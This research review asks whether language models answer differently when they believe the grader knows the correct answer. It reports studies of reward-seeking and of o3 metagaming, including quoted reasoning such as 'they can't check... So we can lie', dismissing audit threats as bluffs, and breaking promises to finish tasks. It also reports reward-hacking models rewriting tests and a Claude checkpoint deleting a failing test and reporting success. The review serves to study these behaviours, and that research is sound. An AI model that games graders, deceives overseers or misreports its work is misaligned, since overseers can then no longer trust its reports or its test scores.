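# Do language models answer differently when they believe the grader knows the correct answer?

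## What a grader can know and why it might matter to a model

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers score its replies during training to shape the model, and in tests (often called evaluations or benchmarks) to measure its performance. The grader that gives the score can be a person, a short program, or a second language model, which researchers call an LLM judge. Some graders compare responses with an answer key, a stored set of correct answers, while others have to judge them unaided. A model that can tell which kind of grader it faces might answer the two differently. For instance, it might give its best guess at the truth to a grader with a key, but give a grader without one whatever answer that grader is likely to believe. If models do this, a score from a test with a key is a poor guide to how they behave when nobody has a key.

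### Two questions and two kinds of grader

A model might be asked whether Uranus or Neptune has the greater mass. The answer is Neptune, although Uranus is slightly wider. A grader with an answer key can look for "Neptune" in the reply without knowing any astronomy. Without the key, the grader has to rely on memory and on how the reply reads, and may vaguely remember that Uranus is bigger.

Some questions call for judgment, such as when a user pastes in a plan for a small bakery and asks whether it is sound. Someone can write an answer key for this too. For example, an accountant might note beforehand that rent would take up half the revenue. A grader with that note checks whether the reply finds the rent problem, while a grader without it decides whether the advice seems sensible. Because the accountant's note is an opinion, a model could contradict it and still be right, which is hardly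 possible with the question about the planets.

Evaluations use both graders that see the correct answer and graders that don't. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a science benchmark, an LLM judge compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it "correct" or "incorrect". Numbers within a set tolerance pass, while partial matches and refusals count as incorrect. The judges in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) rated the truthfulness of models' answers without seeing the benchmark's correct answer, using a five-point scale from clear falsehood to fully truthful.

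In reply to the planet question, "Probably Neptune" is *hedging*, wording that weakens commitment to an answer. So is a list of alternatives such as "Neptune or Uranus". "I don't know" is *abstention*, declining to answer. The two can overlap. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, defines it as refusing to answer but treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty and replies that set out several perspectives without preferring one. The difference matters for scoring because a grader with an answer key can give credit for "probably Neptune", while "I don't know" contains no answer to credit.

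The answer "I am 60% sure it is Neptune" includes a *stated confidence*, the probability of being correct that a model reports in words or numbers. *Calibration* is how closely these reports match results. When a well-calibrated model states 60% confidence, it is correct about 60% of the time. A model also assigns internal probabilities to the words it might produce, and *I-CALM* (2026) notes that these are not identical to its stated confidence. Across four models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by 0.16 to 0.27 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple rescaling cut this error to between 0.005 and 0.032, so the reports did carry information but were on the wrong scale.

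If the user adds, "I'm fairly sure it's Uranus," and the model shifts towards that answer, the model is showing *sycophancy*. The term is commonly defined as a tendency to match the user's beliefs at the expense of true answers, a definition that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to earlier work. This definition fits the planet example better than the bakery example, where the reply may contain no plain falsehood. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader test with three conditions: the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift damages what the paper calls epistemic integrity, which includes factual grounding, calibration and needed correction. Under this test, a reply that praises the baker's courage but doesn't mention the rent is sycophantic even if every sentence in it is true.

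### How scores could teach a model to track the grader

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader has an answer key, a factual answer scores well only by matching it. Without a key, the score depends on the grader's approval, which correct answers often win, but so can fluent answers, flattering answers and answers that share the grader's mistakes. If the training prompts also contain signs of which grader will score the response, as when a coding task comes with automatic tests and a chat does not, a model that responds to those signs will outscore one that ignores them. Training on the scores alone will not discourage this behavior.

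Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the root of this problem in a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI system guards a diamond, and people who watch the camera footage supply the training labels for a component that answers questions about what happened. The component could learn to be a direct translator, which reports what the system has worked out about the room, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. The two give the same answers on easy cases, but when a labeler makes a mistake, training favors the human simulator because it reproduces the mistake.

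*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can learn to tell their raters apart. The researchers trained models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to recognize them from the context and manipulated them while treating the rest properly. In one setting, a booking tool failed, the user could not see the error message, and the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. The user approved because it didn't know, as the model did, that the booking had failed. However, the users were language models, and the 2% differed from the others in how gullible they were, not in whether they had an answer key.

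A model could do all of this without any notion of a grader. It may have learned one way of answering exam questions and another for chats, and the scores would look the same.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives Neptune a 0.6 probability of being the true answer and Uranus 0.4. It can also send a noncommittal reply, such as "astronomers have studied both closely". A grader with the key gives 1 for the true answer and 0 for anything else, so each answer's expected score is its probability of being true. A grader without the key favours Uranus and approves each reply with a fixed probability, regardless of which answer is true.

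| Reply | Expected score, grader with the key | Expected score, grader without the key |
|---|---|---|
| A (Neptune) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B (Uranus) | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Noncommittal | 0 | 0.5 |

A model that maximizes its score answers A to the grader with the key and B to the grader without it. A truthful model answers A to both, so its expected score is 0.4 points lower per answer when the grader lacks the key.

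The zero for the noncommittal reply illustrates a general result. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that when a test-taker doesn't know the answers but knows that a correct answer earns a point and anything else earns zero, abstaining is never the best reply. This holds whatever the test-taker believes, because some answer always has a chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use right-or-wrong marking and give no credit for "I don't know". A stated penalty for wrong answers could make abstaining the best reply.

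If the model is unsure whether the grader holds the key, its choice depends on the probability *q* that the grader does. A earns 0.6*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) and B earns 0.4*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*), so A scores higher only when *q* is above two thirds. A score-maximizer in this example would therefore give B, the answer it thinks false, unless it was fairly confident that the grader could check. The noncommittal reply never earns the most with these figures. If its approval rose from 0.5 to 0.8, however, a score-maximizer would commit to an answer when it knew the grader had the key and give the noncommittal reply when it knew the grader did not.

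The example was also chosen to make the difference visible. If the grader without the key had leaned towards Neptune, the score-maximizer and the truthful model would always have given the same answer. So identical answers to the two graders are weak evidence of truthfulness unless the model has reason to think the graders would reward different things.

### Four cues that are easy to confuse

A cue is anything in the prompt or setting that indicates who will grade the model, what the grader knows or how points are given. "A grader who has the correct answer will mark this" describes what the grader knows without indicating which answer is correct. "The key lists Uranus" gives the model a candidate answer, as does a user who names one. A stated scoring rule, such as one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, specifies how many points a reply earns. A notice that the conversation is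 a test, or that someone is monitoring it, indicates that someone is looking but not what they know. The table lists the case relevant to each cue by section heading.

| Cue | Case |
|---|---|
| The grader has a hidden key | A mathematical model of answers that may be checked (in theory only) |
| The key or a user names an answer | When a user or a grading key names a wrong answer |
| The prompt gives the scoring rule | Stating the scoring rule in the prompt |
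| Someone is testing or monitoring the model | Reasoning about graders during the training of o3 and Claude (mostly observed, not varied) |

Two groups of studies don't fit neatly into any row. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 and gpt-oss-120b changed what the models believed the grader *rewards*. This comes closest to the scoring rule, but the researchers instilled the belief through further training instead of stating it in the prompt. The studies of how graders treat hedged answers vary the grader but not the model's beliefs, so they can show what a model would gain by adapting but not whether any model adapts.

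### Three explanations for a shift

If a model does answer differently after one of these cues, one possible reason is *reward-seeking*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a model that represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. "Grader" here includes both the scoring process in training and a monitor after release. Scoring highly does not by itself make a model a reward-seeker, and neither does reasoning about graders if the model then ignores its conclusions. The paper also treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree and setting. For example, a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat. In the worked example, a model is reward-seeking if it answers Uranus because it expects this grader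 to approve of that answer.

A shift can also be *reasonable adaptation* to an audience, an instruction or new information. Suppose the earlier model, which gives Uranus a probability of 0.4, is told that the key lists Uranus. If such keys are right 95% of the time, Bayes' rule raises that probability to (0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05), or about 0.93. Switching to Uranus is then truthful, even though the key is wrong. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, similarly attribute much factual sycophancy to a generally useful habit of updating that gives too much weight to a user's bare assertion. The four frontier models they tested followed a false claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user.

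They also ran a test close to the question of grader knowledge. A user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model was told either that the user would see its reply or that only a private factual grader would. The suggestion pulled the models towards the wrong answer about equally in both conditions. The models passed comprehension checks, and a side task confirmed that they could use the information when points depended on it, so they had not simply overlooked the instruction. This counts against the idea that the models agreed to please a watching user. The test doesn't show whether the grader's knowledge matters, because the models were told in both conditions that replies would be marked against a hidden correct answer, and no published experiment seems to have varied only that detail.

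Answers may also change because of *habits tied to exam-like wording*. A sentence about an answer key makes a prompt look like an exam, and a model may have learned to answer such prompts tersely and commit to an answer, without any belief about the grader. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how easily a response to format can be mistaken for awareness of a test. The study used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from everyday ones in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When another model rewrote everyday requests in benchmark format, the standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone without the rigid layout had almost no effect. A probe trained on examples that separated layout from purpose made the same error only 7.2% of the time, so the model's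 activity also held some information about purpose.

Abstention has a similar weakness. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that adding an extra answer option can make models decline questions they can solve, even though their reasoning still contains the correct answer. An experimenter who describes a grader and adds an "I don't know" option in the same prompt could easily mistake the option's effect for an effect of the grader description.

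### When only the tone changes

People can explain the same fact differently to an examiner and to a worried friend without being dishonest. Li and colleagues likewise propose that politeness, a friendly tone or an adapted style should not count as sycophancy by itself. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models replying to posts from a forum for unpopular opinions tended to sound more empathetic and less direct when the prompt included emotional context, even where their verdict had not changed.

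Hedging is hard to classify because it is partly tone and partly content. "I'd lean towards Neptune, though I can see why Uranus comes to mind" is gentler than "Neptune" but gives the same answer. Li and colleagues do count hedging as a fault when it replaces a correction the user needed, but LLM judges disagree about when this happens. In one condition of *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), one judge labeled 6.67% of the responses sycophantic and another labeled 35.30% of the same responses sycophantic. Part of the gap came from contradictory labels by the stricter judge. A closer reading suggested that the judges also differed over replies that neither endorsed nor refuted a false premise.

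There is less room for that dispute when a model states its confidence as a number. If a model has the same evidence both times but reports 60% confidence in Neptune to a grader with the answer key and 95% to a grader without it, more than its manner has changed, and at least one of the two reports misstates how sure it is.

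## Changing what o3 and gpt-oss-120b believe about the grader

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research directly tested whether a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader. They changed those beliefs and observed what the model did. They used checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, as well as gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. They taught some copies that the grader rewards one thing and others that it rewards the opposite.

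The study varied what the grader rewards, not what it knows. It can therefore show whether a model acts on a belief about what earns a high score, but not whether a model would infer what a grader is likely to reward from the grader's lack of an answer key.

### Implanting a belief through training documents

The easiest way to give a model such a belief would be to state it in the prompt, but the researchers had two reasons not to rely on this. First, the beliefs were false and often odd, for example that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops, and a model would probably not believe such a claim if it read it in a prompt. Second, a capable model might recognize the statement as a test and do whatever it thought the evaluator wanted. When the researchers tried prompting anyway, both o3 checkpoints tended to favor the grader, but neither did so consistently more than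 the other.

The researchers' main method was *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which means further training an existing model on artificial documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treat a false claim as true. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader prefers a certain style. A language model split the description into separate facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens (word fragments). In one document, an engineer reviewing a colleague's code on video explains that solutions in the favored style pass 96% of the grader's quality checks. The model under study then trained on the documents by predicting each next token, much as it had first learned from ordinary text.

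The documents cover what the grader and other parties prefer. The team checked that they did not show AI models complying, because a model could then imitate the AI in the documents, and its behavior would not show how it treats its grader. Documents without demonstrations can also change a model's behavior in unintended ways. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that documents discussing Claude's tendency to cheat for reward could raise or lower how often a model cheated. Those documents were about the model's own conduct, which the Apollo and OpenAI team deliberately left out of theirs.

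A model trained this way may believe the claim or merely repeat it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deep such beliefs are and concluded that the method often, but not always, implants genuine ones. In their experiments, documents worked best when they were consistent with one another and stated the claim plainly, while realism mattered much less. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that anyone can easily check.

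Early on, Højmark and colleagues found that their models answered direct questions about the implanted claims correctly but often failed to use them when writing code. They made the claims more prominent by removing the prefix that the standard recipe adds to each document and the ordinary text it mixes into the training data. Even then, the models rarely mentioned the claims in some tests.

### Why one belief is not enough

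Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, over ordinary for-loops. If it then writes more comprehensions, it may be seeking the grader's reward, or it may have concluded that users probably like comprehensions too, which the researchers call *belief transfer*. OpenAI's account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that the training may simply have made comprehensions more salient.

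Belief transfer confounded the first experiments. In one, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the regulation, and wrote comprehensions. Its behavior shifted about as much whichever party the documents described, so the researchers could not tell from the shift whom the model was trying to please.

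The solution was to put two parties in conflict and train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and the other learns the reverse. Each copy reads equal amounts about both parties. The researchers then give both copies the same coding tasks and calculate the *grader gap*:

grader gap = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Here *p*₁ is the share of solutions that use comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't, and *p*₂ is the share when users prefer them and the grader doesn't. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over users'. If the model has learned what users want, a wish to serve them would push the gap in the negative direction, so it can't produce a positive one.

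For most comparisons the paper converts the two shares to log-odds before subtracting:

log-odds gap = ln[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)]

The conversion matters for styles that a model almost always or almost never uses, where differences in percentage points tend to be small. For example, a rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by more than five, while an equal rise in percentage points, from 50% to 54%, multiplies them by less than 1.2.

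Besides users, the researchers put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership, which represented the developer, and with fictional EU laws on coding style. They expected the laws to influence a model writing code the least, and included them as a baseline.

### Trying the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model is trying to please, so the researchers first built three models for which this was known. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, using records of tasks in which the three parties wanted different things. When asked directly whom they optimized for, the models named the intended party in 99%, 82% and 94% of cases respectively.

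On a set of short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each of the three models aimed to please. The grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On three further coding evaluations, the method again identified the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models, but it measured the user-pleasing model as slightly favouring the grader.

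The researchers blame that model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader and the user-pleasing version had learned its aim least well. Its training still moved the gap towards users on all four evaluations. Their explanation is plausible, but someone studying an unfamiliar model would not know what result to expect, and so could not tell whether the model or the method was at fault. The method therefore seems more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for deciding whom a single model favors.

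### Coding style over the course of o3's training

The researchers suspected that reinforcement learning (RL) mainly causes reward-seeking. To test this, they took four checkpoints from an RL run that was meant to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training.

They measured three choices of style: comprehensions or for-loops, double or single quotation marks, and code that catches errors or stops on them. They treated these choices as having no correct answer, so that a shift would mainly reflect whose preference the model was following. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions.

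Each copy then worked through 14 coding evaluations. Ten of them also posed a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or disable a safety monitor. The researchers included the dilemmas because they thought ambiguous situations would make a model think harder about what the grader wants. For this comparison, they looked only at the style of the code.

Averaged over all 14 evaluations, the log-odds gap in favor of the grader grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the grader was paired with users, the leadership or EU law. The researchers estimated the probability of a real increase as 1.000 (to three decimal places) in each case. The gaps changed much less in the pairs without the grader, so the late checkpoint had not just become more responsive to any authority in its documents. However, the gap between users and EU law probably grew too (probability 0.98).

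The increase also varied a lot between tasks, and the researchers do not know why. It was clear on the short Python tasks, but on one set of ethical dilemmas the probability that the grader had gained on users was only 0.17, which suggests a decrease. On a set of longer programming exercises, the evidence for an increase was weak against every opponent.

Better recall could produce the same trend, because a checkpoint that recalls the grader's preference more often will follow it more often, even if it is no more inclined to please the grader. The late checkpoint did mention the implanted claims more often in its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer), and nearly all of these mentions were about the grader. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only responses that correctly recalled a party's preference, and the increase remained, with a probability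 of at least 0.997 for each opponent. However, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's responses on each of the ten dilemma tasks, and none on several, so the result depends on a small and unusual sample.

Another possibility is that a more skilled programmer thinks harder about code quality, which brings to mind graders more than users or executives. The researchers suggest testing this by having the grader contradict Python's official style guide, but had not yet run that experiment. They do note that the gap also grew across the dilemma tasks, which are less like routine programming.

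### Breaking a promise to finish a task

Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so the team ran a second experiment on honesty. The documents described situations in which an AI agent can't finish its task without breaking a rule, and can either break it secretly or admit that it failed. For one copy of the model, the grader rewarded finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. For the other copy, these preferences were reversed.

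In the test, the model has to write some code, which requires a restricted file-editing tool. To get access to the tool, it must promise a supervisor never to use it. The model can then finish the task only by breaking its promise. The table gives the share of roughly 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
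|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs automatic tests, which would fail if the model gave up. It described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out. In a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, the two beliefs again made little difference to the early checkpoint and a large difference to the late one.

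The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so the 87% figure doesn't mean that they taught it to deceive. Learning that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished made it keep its promise almost every time.

By contrast, the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents than before. The researchers suspect that the many documents about honesty made honesty more salient, regardless of who was said to want it. This alone can't explain why the two copies of the late checkpoint differed so much, but it makes the checkpoints harder to compare, because the early one may have been reacting largely to the subject of the documents and the late one to the grader's preference.

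This experiment is more relevant than the style tests to what a grader knows, since secretly breaking a promise is rewarded only if the grader accepts it or doesn't notice. But the two sets of documents differed in what the grader rewards, not in what it can find out. For the planet question, this would be like teaching a model that the grader rewards the answer "Uranus" and checking whether the model then gives it. The study measured actions and coding style, so it has no results on hedging, stated confidence or agreement with a user's mistake.

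### Models that had learned to cheat

If the grader gap measures reward-seeking, it should be large in models that have learned to cheat for reward, a behavior called *reward-hacking*. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, supplied two such models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and one on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Redwood had trained both with RL on coding tasks scored by automatic tests, and both had learned to rewrite the tests instead of solving the tasks.

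On the short Python tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b followed the grader's preference about comprehensions far more than the original did. Averaged over the three opponents, the gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood's staff had separately formed the impression that the gpt-oss-120b model learned to cheat faster and reasoned about reward more openly, which fits the difference between the two. A large gap was not guaranteed, since a model might learn one trick, such as marking difficult tests so that they don't run, without a general tendency to do what graders want.

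The documents contained nothing about rewriting tests, so the training seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. The headline figures cover one style on one set of tasks, but the cheating models also had larger gaps on most of the other evaluations. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise-breaking task, where it almost never wrote code that catches errors, regardless of what it had learned about who liked such code.

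The team also checked that the document training had not erased the cheating. On a task with one test that no honest solution could pass, the cheating gpt-oss-120b still passed that test 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the original. But its habits had changed somewhat. It now rewrote the test file in only 2% of attempts, no more often than the original, and instead wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass for that one input.

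### Objections to the o3 results

The o3 checkpoints differ from the model OpenAI released and had no safety training. Safety training might have made them less sensitive to the grader, or it might only have taught them when the grader rewards good behavior. The study can't show which would have happened with o3, and it followed only one training run. The original gpt-oss-120b is some evidence that missing safety training doesn't explain everything, since OpenAI released it as a finished model and it still had a gap of 33 points.

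Another difficulty is that some of the beliefs are stranger than others. It is easier to imagine an automatic grader checking quotation marks than a chief executive caring about them. If o3 became more aware of this during training, it might have believed the documents about the grader more and those about the leadership less, and the gap would have grown without any change in its motives. The paper argues that flaws in the documents can't explain a change between checkpoints, but that is true only if every checkpoint reacts to the flaws in the same way. The researchers asked an early and a late checkpoint to rate the realism of documents on a 20-point scale. The late one gave slightly lower ratings to documents about all four parties, with no sign of a growing preference for those about the grader. The researchers call this weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document it is shown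 may not reflect how much it absorbs in training.

They also searched about 80,000 responses for signs that a model had noticed the implanted beliefs were false, and checked the most suspicious cases by hand. They found one, in which a cheating model wondered whether the information about the grader was a "red herring". The search could only find doubts that a model had written down. The researchers expect that more capable models may notice that their beliefs were changed and hide the behavior that would reveal this.

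Chance variation between training runs is a smaller worry. Nearly every figure comes from a single round of fine-tuning, but when the team ran the same round five times on a smaller model, the results differed by at most six percentage points. The five rounds shared most of their documents, so the true variation is probably somewhat larger, but still much smaller than the 78-point gap in the promise-breaking test.

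Finding no gap in a new model would be harder to interpret than finding a large one. The researchers had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. The absence of a gap could therefore mean either that the model's answers don't depend on what it believes about the grader, or that the documents failed to change that belief.

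## Reasoning about graders during the training of o3 and Claude

Højmark and colleagues gave models beliefs about the grader and measured the effects. Records from ordinary training can show whether models think about graders without being given such beliefs. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published such an analysis, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They studied o3's chains of thought during part of the RL meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training.

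The term *metagaming* comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. For a language model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, a model fixing a bug is metagaming if it reasons about which hidden tests will run on its code. This counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the grader or doesn't decide whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

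The definition excludes cases where the task gives the model everything it can know about the grading. If a model is told in the prompt that the grader has an answer key and takes this into account, it is only using its instructions. The records therefore mostly concern graders that a model inferred or imagined. They can't replace an experiment that varies what the grader knows, but they show whether models consider the grader's knowledge at all.

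### How often o3 thought about oversight

Some of the scenarios were alignment tests, which check whether a model will lie, cheat or deceive its overseers when it has a reason to. The share of responses in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over this stretch of training, although the training contained no alignment scenarios. o3 never wrote this on difficult engineering tasks, which OpenAI uses to measure capability. The broader category of metagaming increased on both kinds of test, according to an automated monitor that read the chains of thought.

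In a test called Log Falsification, an agent records values above a permitted limit and has a reason to falsify its logs. The share of responses with metagaming rose steadily on this test while the chains of thought stayed about the same length, so the increase was not just a result of more reasoning.

In another test, the researchers told o3 that it was taking an evaluation. In one version, a score above a certain threshold would stop OpenAI from deploying the model, and in the other, a score below the threshold would. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tried many definitions of evaluation awareness, and under all of them it increased substantially over training only in the first version. Since o3 knew in both versions that it was being tested, it seems to have speculated further mainly when it had a reason to do badly on purpose.

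The model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to graders or overseers outside the story. The researchers found these terms only by reading many transcripts, and a search for "grader" would have missed them. The model also began to search its working environment for a grader that it assumed was there.

### Reasoning from what someone can check

In one of the alignment tests, the model fills out a private survey that will determine what it may do in a later deployment. It must then send a copy of its answers to an AI safety review board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. In one chain of thought, the late checkpoint read part of the instructions as a sign that "they can't check" and continued, "So we can lie". It then wrote that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the two sets of answers and penalize it for changing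 them.

This resembles the Neptune and Uranus example, where the best answer depended on how likely the grader was to have the answer key. Here the model first assumes there is no chance of a check, then raises its estimate. But this is a single chain of thought that Schoen and Nitishinskaya chose as an illustration, and nobody varied whether the board could compare the answers. Over the whole training run, the model considered more and more kinds of oversight on this test, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. The example also concerns whether the board had a record of the model's earlier answers, not whether it knew the correct answer to a question.

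In a second example, the model had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It first suggested there would be no penalty because "they can't know?" It then reasoned that anyone inspecting the conversation would see the code, and decided to obey. The researchers worry that a model like this might behave well only when it believes someone is watching.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report published with the model, describes a biosecurity evaluation with two competing requirements. To measure what the model was able to do, Anthropic tested a version without its usual tendency to refuse harmful requests. In one transcript, the model favored the requirement that was easier to check. It reasoned that the grader would certainly mark a failure there as wrong, whereas success on the other requirement "likely can't be literally verified by the grader".

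This example is closer to this report's question than the survey is, because the model compares what one grader can and can't verify and answers accordingly. It provides little evidence of how common such reasoning is, because staff read only the five transcripts, out of 780, that an automated check had flagged for signs of deliberate underperformance. Staff would not have read a transcript with similar reasoning but no such signs.

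### After safety training and in real use

The table compares the late checkpoint, from before o3's safety training, with the released model on three tests. In the Impossible Coding Task, the model receives a programming job that it can't complete and may falsely claim to have finished it. In the "Deliberate underperformance" test, a high score would prevent deployment.

| Test and measure | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
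|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task, metagaming | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Log Falsification, metagaming | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Log Falsification, misaligned actions | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberate underperformance, metagaming | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Deliberate underperformance, misaligned actions | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The large drop in Log Falsification could mean that the model learned to keep honest records for good reasons, or that it learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. They point out that a model could get through safety training by adjusting its guess about what the training rewards, without acquiring the values the training is supposed to teach.

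Metagaming was rare in real use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of model turns in a sample from ChatGPT. The figures come from different models and are not comparable. Neither includes reasoning that a model kept out of its chain of thought.

These rates may be low partly because few requests give a model any reason to think about graders. In a forum discussion of the work, one of the researchers reported seeing almost no reasoning of this kind in some settings, including very simple coding tasks and single-turn chats, even before safety training. It was also almost absent in about 100 scenarios where the user explicitly permitted an action that would otherwise be worrying. Only one of these, a request for a convincing phishing email for a training course, prompted long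 reasoning about grading. The researcher's informal explanation was that the model usually just follows instructions, and starts to wonder about the grading when following them might be wrong. If so, a plain question about Neptune would probably not lead o3 to write anything about its grader.

### A scoring hint that conflicts with an instruction

The o3 researchers also built a toy environment to test what the model would do when an instruction conflicted with the reward. The prompt gave a direct instruction but also contained a hint that a different response, an odd number, would earn the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. Rewording the instructions changed the rates considerably, but the late checkpoint's rate was still the highest.

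A model may follow a conspicuous hint because it mistakenly thinks the user wants it to. The late checkpoint's behavior was hard to explain entirely as this kind of misunderstanding. It followed the hint even when the researchers wrote it in an obscure programming language that the model had to decode by reasoning alone. It also still used the hint some of the time when they told it, with increasing emphasis, that they did not want it to.

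The researchers then added threats to the prompts. Some prompts stated how likely an audit was. The late checkpoint responded somewhat to this figure, but it was still willing to use the hint when an audit was almost certain. Other prompts promised that people would read the model's reasoning whenever it used the hint, but this did not reduce the rate of hint use to zero. In several chains of thought, the model dismissed the promise as a bluff.

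A model trying to maximize its score should have stopped using the hint once the stated audit rate was high enough, if it believed that rate and expected the auditors to penalize it. The late checkpoint may have kept using the hint because it doubted the threat, expected no penalty, or was following a habit. Its chains of thought support the first explanation in at least some cases. A model might also doubt a statement that its grader has no answer key. The threats also concerned whether the model would be audited, not whether the auditor would know the correct answer.

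### Grader awareness that never reaches the text

Chains of thought show only what a model writes. Anthropic has also looked for signs of graders in the internal activity of its Claude models. At each token, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which a tool called a *natural language autoencoder* translates into a short English description. If the description refers to a grader but the model's own text doesn't, Anthropic calls this unverbalized grader awareness.

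These descriptions are not transcripts of the model's thoughts, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 acknowledges that the tool that produces them can hallucinate. On its own, a description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gave the first examples in April 2026. In one training task, the model had to work without macros or scripts. It used macros anyway and labeled its work as done without them. The tool's descriptions of the label mentioned signaling to "potential checkers". In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The tool's descriptions referred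 to a grader at about a tenth of the tokens, and one mentioned a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests".

The prompt for the second task mentioned a reward, so the model had good reason to expect grading, but it never wrote about being graded. Anthropic called the phenomenon rare and did not test whether it affected the model's behavior. A second technique for reading internal activity found signs that the model knew it was breaking rules in the deletion case, but no signs of grader awareness. Anthropic suspects that this technique was not sensitive enough.

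### How common it was in Opus 4.8

Early in the training of Claude Opus 4.8, some of the model's reasoning about graders was explicit. One user wanted a post added to a business's social media schedule, with no hashtags in the text. While deciding whether to add a signature, the model listed what "the grader probably checks". The task didn't mention a grader, although the bare computer with only one usable program suggested that this was not an ordinary session. In another task, the user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might show a different date, rather than asking what the user meant.

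Anthropic saw no clear cases of this kind in the finished model. It still found the early cases concerning, because they implied that the model at that stage prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding.

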